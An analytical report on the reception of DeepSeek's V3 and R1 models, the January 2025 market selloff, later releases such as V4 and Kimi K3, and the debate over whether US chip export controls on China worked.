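DeepSeek had already published the $6 million training figure with V3, so the figure alone can't explain the delay. It did shape the reaction once people were paying attention. Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) attributed that Monday's share moves in Asia to the claim that the model had cost much less to develop. Few readers would have known that the figure was for the older V3, or that it left out most of the company's spending.

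Price has a similar weakness as an explanation. R1 cost about a 27th as much to use as o1, but Google's model cost even less. Patel and colleagues added that Google's model beat R1 on the only three benchmarks Google reported. They suggested that Google's weak marketing and poor user experience held it back, and that R1 drew attention partly because people were surprised that it came from China. Google initially offered its model on a site for developers, where the general public would not have come across it.

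Even specialists overlooked Google's reasoning model, which by 27 January had been available for over a month. That day, the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that before R1, "o1 stood alone as the only reasoning model on the market" (quoted in Gruber, 2025).

Visible reasoning probably helped the app. OpenAI reserved o1 for paying customers and showed them only a summary of its reasoning, so for many people R1 was the first model whose reasoning they could read. The November preview also showed its reasoning, on a website, but attracted little attention. It had no phone app, no published weights and no paper explaining the method.

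V3 is the closest comparison to R1. It came from the same company and also had open weights, a published training cost and eventually the app, but it was not a reasoning model. That difference mattered commercially as well as technically. R1 could be called "as good as o1", the market leader's newest product, while V3 had been matched with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The comparison with o1 was also simple enough for a journalist to explain in one line.

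None of this explains why the market fell on Monday rather than earlier. R1 had been public for four full trading days by Friday 24 January without a crash. Taboga attributes the delay to the time adoption figures and outside analyses took to circulate. The app's rise to first place on Sunday best fits the timing of a fall on Monday morning, as it gave investors who knew nothing about benchmarks a sign that DeepSeek was real competition.

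The effect of the political calendar is harder to test, because there was only one inauguration to observe. Stargate announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres in the same week that a Chinese company seemed to need only $6 million. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) set the two side by side. V3 had appeared when many American journalists and traders were on holiday. The timing may well have made R1 a bigger political story, but it is less likely to have led people to download DeepSeek's app.

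### "Sputnik moment" and "wake-up call"

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post on Sunday 26 January. Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, shocked Americans into spending heavily on science and space. Kai-Fu Lee had made the same comparison in a 2018 book, but about China, which he thought had been shocked into action when a Google program beat the world's best players at the board game Go.

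The next day, after the markets had fallen, President Trump said DeepSeek should be a "wakeup call" for American AI companies and praised its open approach, according to Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape*. By 6 February, many people were already calling it a Sputnik moment, Sinofsky and Casado (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek* on a16z's site.

The comparison with Sputnik fails on its most important point, because the Soviet Union reached orbit first, whereas R1 matched a kind of model that OpenAI had shown four months earlier. Malik (2025) argued in the British newspaper The Observer that the analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. Thompson also rejected it, but still considered DeepSeek important for geopolitics. Siegler, a technology writer, preferred to take it literally, arguing that the US was already close to reaching space in 1957 and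 that Sputnik made it move faster. This reading is easier to defend because it requires only that R1 made Americans work faster.

The entrepreneur Neal Khosla claimed on 24 January that DeepSeek was a Chinese state "psyop" that faked its low costs to make American AI unprofitable. He offered no evidence. In an article calling DeepSeek a gift to the American people, a16z said such allegations were unconvincing because Chinese researchers were so good at mathematics.

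Talk of a race was already common in Washington and did not depend on DeepSeek. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race towards AI with general human-level ability. On 23 January 2025, four days before the crash, Trump signed an order on AI that set "global AI dominance" as the goal. R1 widened the audience for this talk, because millions of people who had never read a report on AI policy now had a Chinese AI app on their phones.

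The available figures measure attention to DeepSeek, not how often the press or politicians used the language of a race before and after R1. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about five families of AI models among 17 communities on the social network Bluesky from January 2025 to August 2026. Posts about DeepSeek reached the highest peak of the five, around R1's launch, then fell to a low, flat level. The study is good evidence that the attention was brief, though a post that mentions DeepSeek need not mention China, and the communities were mostly academics, artists and people interested in AI.

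### What people used DeepSeek to argue

Within days, people were citing R1 in support of policies that contradicted one another. Most had supported the same policies before it came out.

| Who | Lesson drawn from DeepSeek | Position before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Cheaper AI will greatly increase its use | Microsoft said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year |
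| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Computing power matters more than ever | Called in July 2024 for much more American AI infrastructure, to stay ahead of authoritarian states |
| Dean Ball, policy analyst | A federal law should override burdensome state rules on AI | Opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024 |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | Open models are overtaking closed ones | Had defended open models for years |
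| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Chip controls matter even more | Called for stronger controls in a newspaper article on 6 January |
| Nvidia | DeepSeek did good work with chips that complied with the rules | Attacked the diffusion framework on 13 January |
| Lina Khan, former competition regulator | Protecting big technology companies from competition makes them complacent | Had brought competition cases against them since 2021 |

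Siegler complained that Khan, Altman and Nadella were fitting DeepSeek into their own narratives. Ball also thought that wider policy agendas were driving much of the exaggerated commentary, but went on to call for a federal law in the same list of notes. We can therefore learn little about whether R1 was evidence for a policy from the number of people who cited DeepSeek in support of it. Their agendas don't make their arguments wrong, though, and someone who had predicted that Chinese companies would catch up was entitled to mention it when one did.

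Nvidia was in the most awkward position because it needed to reassure investors that DeepSeek was no threat to chip sales while persuading the government that selling chips to China was harmless. On the day of the crash it called R1 "an excellent AI advancement", as *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reported, and stressed that running such models takes large numbers of its chips. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, cited R1 to argue that China should get fewer of those chips.

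Andreessen's firm, a16z, also had money at stake, because it had invested in open-model developers such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs. It had repeatedly warned that America might lose its lead to China. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen had argued that governments should leave open models alone and that the greatest risk from AI was that China would win. The firm still uses DeepSeek to make this argument. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), its other founder blames the Biden administration's preference for closed models for China's lead in open ones, and claims that DeepSeek runs "inside every major US company and university lab". That is surely an exaggeration, but the OpenRouter figures give some support to the complaint about open models, since they show other developers' models gaining most of the market.

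Altman did change course on open models. Four days after the crash he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about them, and in August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. This is the clearest case of R1 changing what an American developer did. Taboga counts gpt-oss among the American responses to Chinese competition, along with Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, but those two are weaker examples because both companies were already releasing open models in 2024.

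### How China read it

The Chinese government noticed DeepSeek before American investors did. On 20 January, the day R1 came out and a week before the crash, state television showed Liang Wenfeng at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people for comments on the government's annual work report.

Reactions in China ranged from patriotic excitement to caution. Feng Ji, who heads the studio behind the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, described DeepSeek as an achievement that could affect the nation's destiny. Kai-Fu Lee felt vindicated, because he had long predicted that Americans would make the breakthroughs and Chinese companies would be better and faster at engineering. But Chinese technologists discussing R1 among themselves soon after its release did not claim victory. They thought OpenAI's vast spending made sense, since exploring the next generation of models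 takes far more resources than following. Liang had already said in a July 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

On 17 February Xi Jinping met private business leaders in Beijing, his first meeting of that kind since 2018. The subject was the government's support for private companies after several years of tough regulation. Liang attended, as did Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who had largely disappeared from public life after criticising regulators in 2020. Liang's presence showed official favour, but foreign coverage tended to go further and treat it as a sign that DeepSeek had become a national champion. Xi was courting private business as a whole, and Liang was not among the six speakers listed in the official account, who included the heads of Huawei and Xiaomi.

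Chinese investors and companies mostly treated R1 as something to use. Shares in Iflytek, a Chinese AI company that investors linked to DeepSeek, surged on 27 January, and Zhao found a larger gain among AI-exposed companies in China than in the US. Zhao also asked listed Chinese companies, on official investor Q&A websites, whether they were using DeepSeek's models. Of the 925 that replied, 23 percent said they had deployed one and another 32 percent said they planned to. Those numbers are probably too high for companies in general, because saying yes publicly could lift a company's share price. They still suggest a quick, practical response in a country where ChatGPT was not available.

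### V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's V4 suggests that a strong Chinese model is not enough on its own to cause a panic. When it came out in April 2026, it was far more capable than R1 and about as close to the best American models as R1 had been. But Huynh and colleagues found no later peak for DeepSeek on Bluesky comparable to the one in January 2025. By the time of V4, people expected DeepSeek to produce a capable, cheap model.

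Moonshot's Kimi K3 got a stronger reaction from investors in July 2026, and a faster one. Taboga compared the two episodes:

| Change in price, percent | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Index of chip companies | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
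| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1 |
| Z.ai | Not yet listed | −35.1 |

The American indexes fell by almost the same amount, but the biggest losers in July were Moonshot's Chinese rivals. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had ranked first among open models for only a month when K3 overtook it. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models, lost only about 1 percent each, presumably because they have large businesses besides AI. Unofficial futures that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0 and 1.8 percent, though few people trade them.

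K3 gave investors no new reason to doubt demand for chips. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and K3 used many tokens per answer. Running the full Artificial Analysis test suite on K3 cost $2,437, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Claude Fable 5. Customers benefit from a 29 percent saving over OpenAI's model, but R1's token prices had been 96 percent lower than o1's.

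The July figures are less reliable than the January ones. They cover two trading days instead of one, and during those days fighting between the US and Iran escalated and investors were already selling chip shares. Some of the fall in Nvidia and Alphabet probably had nothing to do with Moonshot. The drop of more than a third in Z.ai's shares is much harder to attribute to the fighting.

Moonshot itself was short of computing power. Within days of K3's release, demand exceeded what the company's servers could handle, and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

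## Did V3 and R1 show that the chip controls had failed?

V3 and R1 exposed a serious mistake in the first general chip controls, issued in October 2022, but they are weak evidence about the stricter rules that replaced those controls a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to stay just within the 2022 limits. In early 2025, critics took this as proof that chip controls don't work, while supporters concluded that the US should have tightened them sooner. The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of the controls.

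### How Nvidia kept selling to China

In October 2022, BIS required a licence for any chip that reached two thresholds at once. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set the first at 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The second was a processing score of 4,800, calculated as:

processing score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

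By Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS evidently set both thresholds to catch it. The H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit. But a chip below either threshold needed no licence, however far it exceeded the other, so Nvidia lowered the data rate and left the processing speed unchanged.

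| Chip | Processing score | Data rate (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | About 2,400 | 900 | No | No |

The 2022 rule also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach the thresholds, so a speed limit in software would not have been enough. Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses, which the company can blow after manufacture to permanently switch off defective parts. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their data links, turning them into A800s. In November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia could therefore state that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit, as The Express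 Tribune reported. At least two large Chinese server makers were already offering the A800.

The H800 required slightly more redesign. Nvidia confirmed in March 2023 that the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Jensen Huang told reporters that young Chinese companies building large language models could expect excellent cloud services with Nvidia's technology. High-Flyer started DeepSeek two months later.

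US officials had not known about the fuses. According to CSIS, they expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to develop a new chip for China. Former officials said the government had recognised the problem by December 2022, and RAND puts the date a month earlier, but BIS did not act until October 2023. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China for the 12 months to the end of that October, though this included chips that few people use for AI. When the first restrictions arrived in August 2022, Nvidia had warned that $400 million of quarterly sales was at risk (Fortune, 2023). The A800 and H800 seem to have saved most of that business.

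The H800 worked nearly as well as the H100. There was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while the H800 was on sale, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. DeepSeek used at most about 15 percent of each H800's processing units for communication between chips, and an H100 would have needed some of its units for this too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the old two-part test in October 2023. A senior official told reporters that the update was "really focused" on closing loopholes, according to Export Compliance Daily. In the new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS told companies that had wanted more time to prepare for the 2022 controls that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. But BIS itself had left the H800 on sale for more than six months.

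### The argument that the controls had failed

Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. American companies with nearly unlimited computing power have little reason to use it carefully, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not succeed by adding more chips, so they looked for efficient training methods. Brookings expected China to eventually make its own leading chips, which would give it both plentiful computing power and better methods. The commentary recommended that the US try to outrun China through investment and light regulation.

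Brookings also described two older weaknesses. Chinese buyers could get restricted chips on a black market, and they could rent computing power in other countries without importing anything.

Even if the controls hurt Chinese companies, they may still have been a bad idea. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* argued that without them, Chinese companies might have copied the American approach of spending huge sums on chips. The restrictions pushed them towards cheap models that run on modest hardware, and such models spread faster. Within two months of R1's release, Chinese companies and public bodies had built DeepSeek's models into internet services, electric cars, schools and local government. If a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it, the controls might have helped China win the more important contest.

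Nvidia made a commercial version of the argument. It called DeepSeek's work "fully export control compliant", a phrase Amodei quotes, implying that selling chips within the rules was nothing to worry about. It also argued that every chip it could not sell in China meant more demand for Huawei. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, put this point to Amodei in February 2025. That month, Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei gave the argument some support. He told Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about the US controls, and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

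### The argument that they had worked, or needed more time

Supporters of the controls replied that the full restrictions had barely started. DeepSeek's parent company had bought its A100s before any controls, and the H800s used to train V3 were presumably shipped before the October 2023 ban. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) dated the full controls from that month. A new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and reach customers, and Nvidia had only recently begun to deliver Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. On this view, a fixed performance limit has little effect on China in the first year, but the effect grows as chips sold elsewhere improve and those in Chinese data centres wear out.

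They also argued that better methods make chips more valuable. The Foundation compared DeepSeek's efficiency to a way of driving ten times as far on the same petrol, which would make a large oil reserve worth more. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to far more chips.

Amodei's main argument was that the controls could let through enough chips for V3 and still keep China out of the race to build AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He expected such AI to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that a country can hide $1 billion of chip purchases, but not $100 billion and probably not $10 billion. In the ChinaTalk interview, he added that a two-year American lead would leave room to spend six months of it making AI safe, which neither side could do if they were level.

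CSIS blamed DeepSeek's success largely on the flawed 2022 rule, but thought the biggest effects of the controls were still to come, as AI companies increased their computing power tenfold and then a hundredfold. After R1's release, DeepSeek had outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it had probably run out of chips to serve them.

### What Liang Wenfeng said about chips

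Supporters of the controls often quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang, who told a Chinese business publication in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. ChinaTalk published a translation of the interview as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race* (2024). The remark is good evidence that the embargo mattered to him. He made it six months before R1, when few people in Washington had heard of DeepSeek, so he had little to gain from exaggerating. But he didn't say how much better DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

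CSIS also reports Liang as saying that US restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result, which it attributes to their use of H800s. In the July 2024 interview, Liang gave the same numbers but explained them differently. He estimated that the best Chinese work was about half as efficient as the best foreign work in model design and training, and perhaps also half as efficient in its use of data, for aTotal gap of four times. He did not mention chips in that answer and thought research could close the gap, so if CSIS was relying on this interview, it misread him.

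His estimate is also a problem for Brookings' argument that scarcity produces efficiency. After 21 months of chip controls, Liang still thought Chinese companies were less efficient than the best foreign ones, which suggests that any gains from scarcity had not yet closed the gap.

Other parts of the interview better support the critics' case. Liang said DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models from limited resources, and that "more investments do not equal more innovation." He also thought Chinese chipmakers struggled because they had only second-hand information and no supporting technical community, and that China needed people working at the frontier to build that community.

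Liang discussed chips again two years later. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes of an investor meeting that circulated in late July 2026. According to the minutes, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he bought from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese industry. He expected the foreign hold on hardware to weaken over time and was cautiously optimistic about training models on Huawei's chips. Nobody has published an official version of the minutes, but Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round, which suggests they were at least partly genuine. If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek could still get foreign chips after the bans.

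### Stop China, slow it down or limit its scale?

The verdict on the controls depends on which aim they are judged by, and people attributed several to them:

| Aim | Source | What V3 and R1 showed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold China to chips of 2017 quality | Officials' expectations in 2022, according to CSIS | The controls failed at this for about a year |
| Limit AI for weapons, military decisions and surveillance | The October 2022 rule | Very little, because both are general-purpose models |
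| Keep as large a lead as possible | Jake Sullivan | The lead was small, but it might have been smaller without controls |
| Limit China's total computing power | Foundation for American Innovation | Very little, because V3 needed only 2,048 chips |
| Keep China from getting millions of chips by 2026–27 | Amodei | Nothing yet |

The last two aims come from people who wrote after R1 and so could choose aims that R1 had not already defeated. But their choice has some basis in the older documents. In 2022, BIS wrote that it intended to "limit" China's ability to obtain advanced chips and develop AI for harmful uses.

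Amodei overstated his case when he told ChinaTalk that the controls "were never really designed" to keep DeepSeek from having tens of thousands of chips. He was thinking partly of smuggling, which no rule stops completely. But the 2022 rule made no exception for small sales. BIS planned to refuse most licence applications, and officials thought they had ended legal sales of anything as good as an A100. Stopping only very large purchases is a realistic aim for such a rule, but it was not their original aim.

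The available evidence on smuggling is consistent with the controls meeting Amodei's more modest aim. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. By mid-2024, The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At $32,000 a chip, eight $100 million deals would buy about 25,000 chips, which is plenty to train another V3 but a small fraction of a million.

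Rented computing power is a harder problem for supporters of the controls. Amodei worried less about companies renting chips than owning them, because the US can cut off a remote customer instantly, whereas a company that owns chips can keep training models. But he acknowledged that the customer keeps any models it has already trained. The Foundation thought this gap in the controls was serious enough to need a new law.

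### Could DeepSeek have made V3 without the H800?

RAND argued that if BIS had closed the gap earlier, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which have 6.7 times less processing speed than the H100. Pretraining took 54 days on 2,048 H800s, so on the same number of H20s it would have taken up to:

54 × 6.7 ≈ 360 days

DeepSeek could have finished training in the original time with about 13,700 H20s. The real penalty would probably have been smaller, because the H20 has faster links than the H800 and its processors would have spent less time waiting for data. A delay of several months would still have mattered to a company trying to catch up.

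But DeepSeek had another option in High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s. V3's pretraining took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. If the A100s had run at 25 percent of their top speed, close to the share Epoch AI estimated for the H800s, the work would have taken:

3.7 × 10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 312 trillion × 0.25) ≈ 4.7 million seconds, or 55 days

In practice it would have been harder, because a design that constantly sends data between experts is difficult to run on 10,000 older chips, and DeepSeek and High-Flyer needed those chips for experiments and trading. Still, the calculation suggests that a perfect rule in October 2022 might have delayed V3 without preventing it. Supporters of the controls are right that DeepSeek benefited from a gap that BIS later closed, but closing it in time might have changed less than they imply.

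Nobody can say with much confidence what would have happened without any controls. CSIS thought that without them China might already have been ahead of the US, because before the controls its companies spent nearly as much on data centres and produced more AI patents. The Foundation predicted that if the US lifted the controls in 2025, tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips would go to China. This seems too high for the near future, given that xAI's Colossus, then the largest AI computing cluster, had 200,000 chips. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, because Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get and could have used them to run more experiments and serve more users.

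The chip shortage also affects how much the controls cost American companies. CSIS pointed out that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison described begging Huang for more chips at a dinner with Elon Musk. A chip that Nvidia couldn't sell in China therefore went to another buyer, usually an American one, and Nvidia lost little revenue at first. It would lose more once supply caught up with demand, especially if Chinese customers had switched to Huawei by then.

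### Did scarcity make DeepSeek innovative?

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek described which parts of V3 they had designed around the H800, including the four-server limit and the overlap of communication with calculation. They also avoided one common way of splitting calculations between chips, because the H800's slower links made it inefficient, and added a fast network card for every chip. An unrestricted company would have had much less reason to do some of this, so Brookings was right that the controls caused some innovation.

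But these techniques mainly made up for the interconnect speed that Nvidia had cut from the H800 to satisfy the rule. V3's biggest saving came from its mixture-of-experts design, which sends a lot of data between chips and was therefore harder to use with the H800's slow links.

Liang's interviewer had heard that latent attention, which reduces the memory needed for long answers, came from one young researcher's personal interest. Liang replied that the researcher had summarised how attention methods were developing and decided to design an alternative, and that a team then spent months making it work. He didn't mention chip shortages. Leading American companies were already training in 8-bit numbers, although they faced no chip embargo.

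A general shortage of chips could still have encouraged all of this, whatever the speed of the links. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the largest companies' huge clusters put similar work out of reach for smaller teams. But this is true for small companies everywhere, and High-Flyer was known for its focus on efficient computing before the controls existed. CSIS added that every leading AI company was looking for efficiency improvements anyway, because such improvements save so much money. V3's cost supports this, since it was probably within a factor of two of the existing trend.

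RAND also replied that if having less computing power led to better innovation, small start-ups would lead the field. But Brookings had argued only that scarcity pushes engineers towards efficiency, which can be true even if they would achieve more with plenty of chips. To show that the controls sped China up overall, though, Brookings needed to show that the efficiency gained from scarcity outweighed the computing power lost. If the controls halved a company's computing power, scarcity would have to make it more than twice as efficient for it to come out ahead.

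RAND's figure of a halving in required computing power every eight months gives a rough idea of the stakes. If better methods are the only way to make up for missing chips, then:

delay in months ≈ 8 × log₂(how many times more computing power the rival has)

The formula puts a rival with twice the computing power 8 months ahead, one with three times the power 13 months ahead, and one with ten times the power 27 months ahead. Amodei guessed that the largest American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which would imply a lag of 8 to 13 months. The measured lags were shorter, at about six months for V3 and four for R1. This is unsurprising, because the formula ignores what a follower can learn from published research and the leader's products. The shorter lags also suggest that DeepSeek's chip shortage was still fairly mild in early 2025, as Amodei believed.

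The Diplomat's claim that scarcity changed China's whole approach to AI soon looked doubtful, because Chinese companies had learned to manage with fewer chips but still wanted as many as they could get. In late January 2025, China announced a plan to invest one trillion yuan, about $139 billion, in AI data centres. Alibaba then announced very large chip purchases. A DeepSeek job advertisement described human-level AI as the "violent beauty" of multiplying models, data and computing power.

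The prediction that cheap models would spread quickly in China is more plausible. But serving millions of people also takes chips, as DeepSeek's outages probably showed. China could still buy the H20, which runs models well, so the controls of early 2025 were weakest in the area where The Diplomat expected China to do well.

### Why both sides felt vindicated

The same facts fitted either story:

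| Fact | Critics' reading | Supporters' reading |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 weakened chips | China doesn't need the best chips | The H800 was nearly as good as the best, and BIS has since banned it |
| V3 needed relatively little computing power | Scarcity forced DeepSeek to be efficient | American companies can use the same methods on more chips |
| Liang complained about the embargo | China has a stronger reason to build its own chips | The controls are hurting |
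| DeepSeek may have had smuggled H100s | The controls leak | Without controls it would have had nothing but H100s |

A weak V3 would probably not have settled the argument either. Supporters would have credited the controls for the weakness, and critics could have said that the US was giving up sales to hold back companies that were no threat. Before December 2024, neither side had said which result from a Chinese company would change its mind.

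V3 is strong evidence that the 2022 rule failed, because officials had expected that rule to keep chips like the H800 out of China. But V3 is weak evidence about the 2023 rule, because DeepSeek probably had its H800s before that rule took effect.

Some of the disagreement was about how soon China would catch up in chips and when AI would reach its critical period, so people could agree on every fact about V3 and still disagree about the controls. RAND believed Huawei was falling further behind, since its Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as fast as its first Ascend 910, while leading companies tripled performance from one generation to the next. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he thought this was almost irrelevant because the critical period for AI would come by 2030 at the latest. Someone who expects AI to develop more slowly should worry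 much more about the controls helping Huawei.

### Predictions that later years could test

Both sides did make claims about the future, although few came with dates.

| Who | Prediction | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Several American companies will have millions of chips, and well-enforced controls can keep China from getting as many | 2026–27 |
| Amodei | Huawei's chips will not come close to American ones | "Anytime soon" |
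| RAND | Controls on chipmaking equipment will keep Huawei falling further behind | No date |
| Foundation for American Innovation | The American hardware lead will become clear and keep growing as Chinese stockpiles age | "The years ahead" |
| CSIS | SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, will remain stuck at about its current level of technology | "Many years" |
| Brookings | Other Chinese companies will develop efficient training methods | No date |
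| Brookings | China will make its own leading-edge chips | No date |
| The Diplomat | China may have the advantage in spreading AI through its economy | No date |
| Ren Zhengfei | China will be over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors | 2028 |

Brookings' prediction about other Chinese companies has largely come true, since Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all released strong models. But supporters of the controls also expected efficient methods to spread, so these releases don't favour either side. The prediction that China will make leading-edge chips has no deadline, so it is almost impossible to disprove.

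The most useful test combines China's share of the world's computing power with the lag of its models. If the share falls and the lag grows, the supporters were right that chips are decisive. If the share falls sharply for several years and the lag stays the same, the critics were right that Chinese companies can manage without them. If the share doesn't fall, the controls aren't limiting China's computing power, and a short lag can't show whether chips matter. The lag of most leading Chinese models stayed between four and eight months until the middle of 2026, so the answer depends on how many chips Chinese companies could use during that time.

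## What has happened to Chinese labs' chip supply since?

By early 2026 Chinese companies could use computing power equal to roughly 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, about 14 percent of the world's total. About half came from smuggled chips or data centres they rented abroad. DeepSeek still took 16 months after V3 to release V4, and then did not have enough chips to serve it properly.

### DeepSeek's attempt to switch to Huawei

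After R1, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek tried to train its next large model on them but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed common complaints that Ascend chips are unstable, exchange data slowly, and have worse software than Nvidia's. The engineers had more success running finished models on the chips. Running a model is easier than training one, because a training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks, and one faulty chip or slow link can delay the rest.

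The release dates fit this account. V3 came out seven months after V2, but V4 did not arrive until late April 2026, and in between DeepSeek released only updates to V3 and R1. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates reporting from the Chinese news site 36Kr, which attributed the delay to moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend and to changes in how DeepSeek made decisions. 36Kr also reported a serious training failure in mid-2025. DeepSeek lost researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi over the same period, so chips were probably not the only problem.

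Beijing also caused some of the chip trouble. In ChinaTalk's view, DeepSeek, more than any other Chinese company, had to prove that Chinese hardware works, while its rivals relied on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips abroad. Supporters of the controls can reply that Beijing would promote Huawei's chips less if Washington could not cut off the supply of Nvidia's.

### Which chips V4 used

Nobody outside DeepSeek can say with confidence which chips trained V4. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled chips for its new model, and that smugglers had taken the hardware apart in other countries and sent the parts to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that it "seems far-fetched", according to an AFP article carried by China Money Network. DeepSeek did not comment.

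Two months later a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwell chips, which the US bars Nvidia from selling to China. The official thought the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them, Arab News reported. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs of American chips, which makes the claim hard to test because finding no signs would also be consistent with it.

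When V4 came out, Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. ChinaTalk concluded that V4 had still been trained on Nvidia chips, but described DeepSeek as stuck with old Hoppers, which contradicts the official's account. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), mentions Nvidia and Huawei chips only once, saying that DeepSeek tested a method of overlapping communication with calculation on both. DeepSeek published the Nvidia version of the software for this method.

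The size of the training run does not settle the question either. V4-Pro, the larger version, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for V3, that comes to:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This is about three times as much compute as V3 needed. If the chips ran as efficiently as they did for V3, pretraining V4 would take 7.9 million H800-hours, or 33 days on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had. DeepSeek could therefore have pretrained V4 on chips that were legal to buy before October 2023, though the smuggling reports may well be true.

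A threefold increase in 16 months is small, though. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing resources behind AI models grow 4.6-fold a year, or almost eightfold in 16 months. DeepSeek was also short of chips for running the model. It said in its announcement that a lack of high-end computing power limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle, and that the price would fall significantly once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year.

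### How large the gap in compute is

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The comparison leaves out Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which are much richer. These figures also can't be compared with Amodei's two- to threefold guess for DeepSeek, because they cover different Chinese companies.

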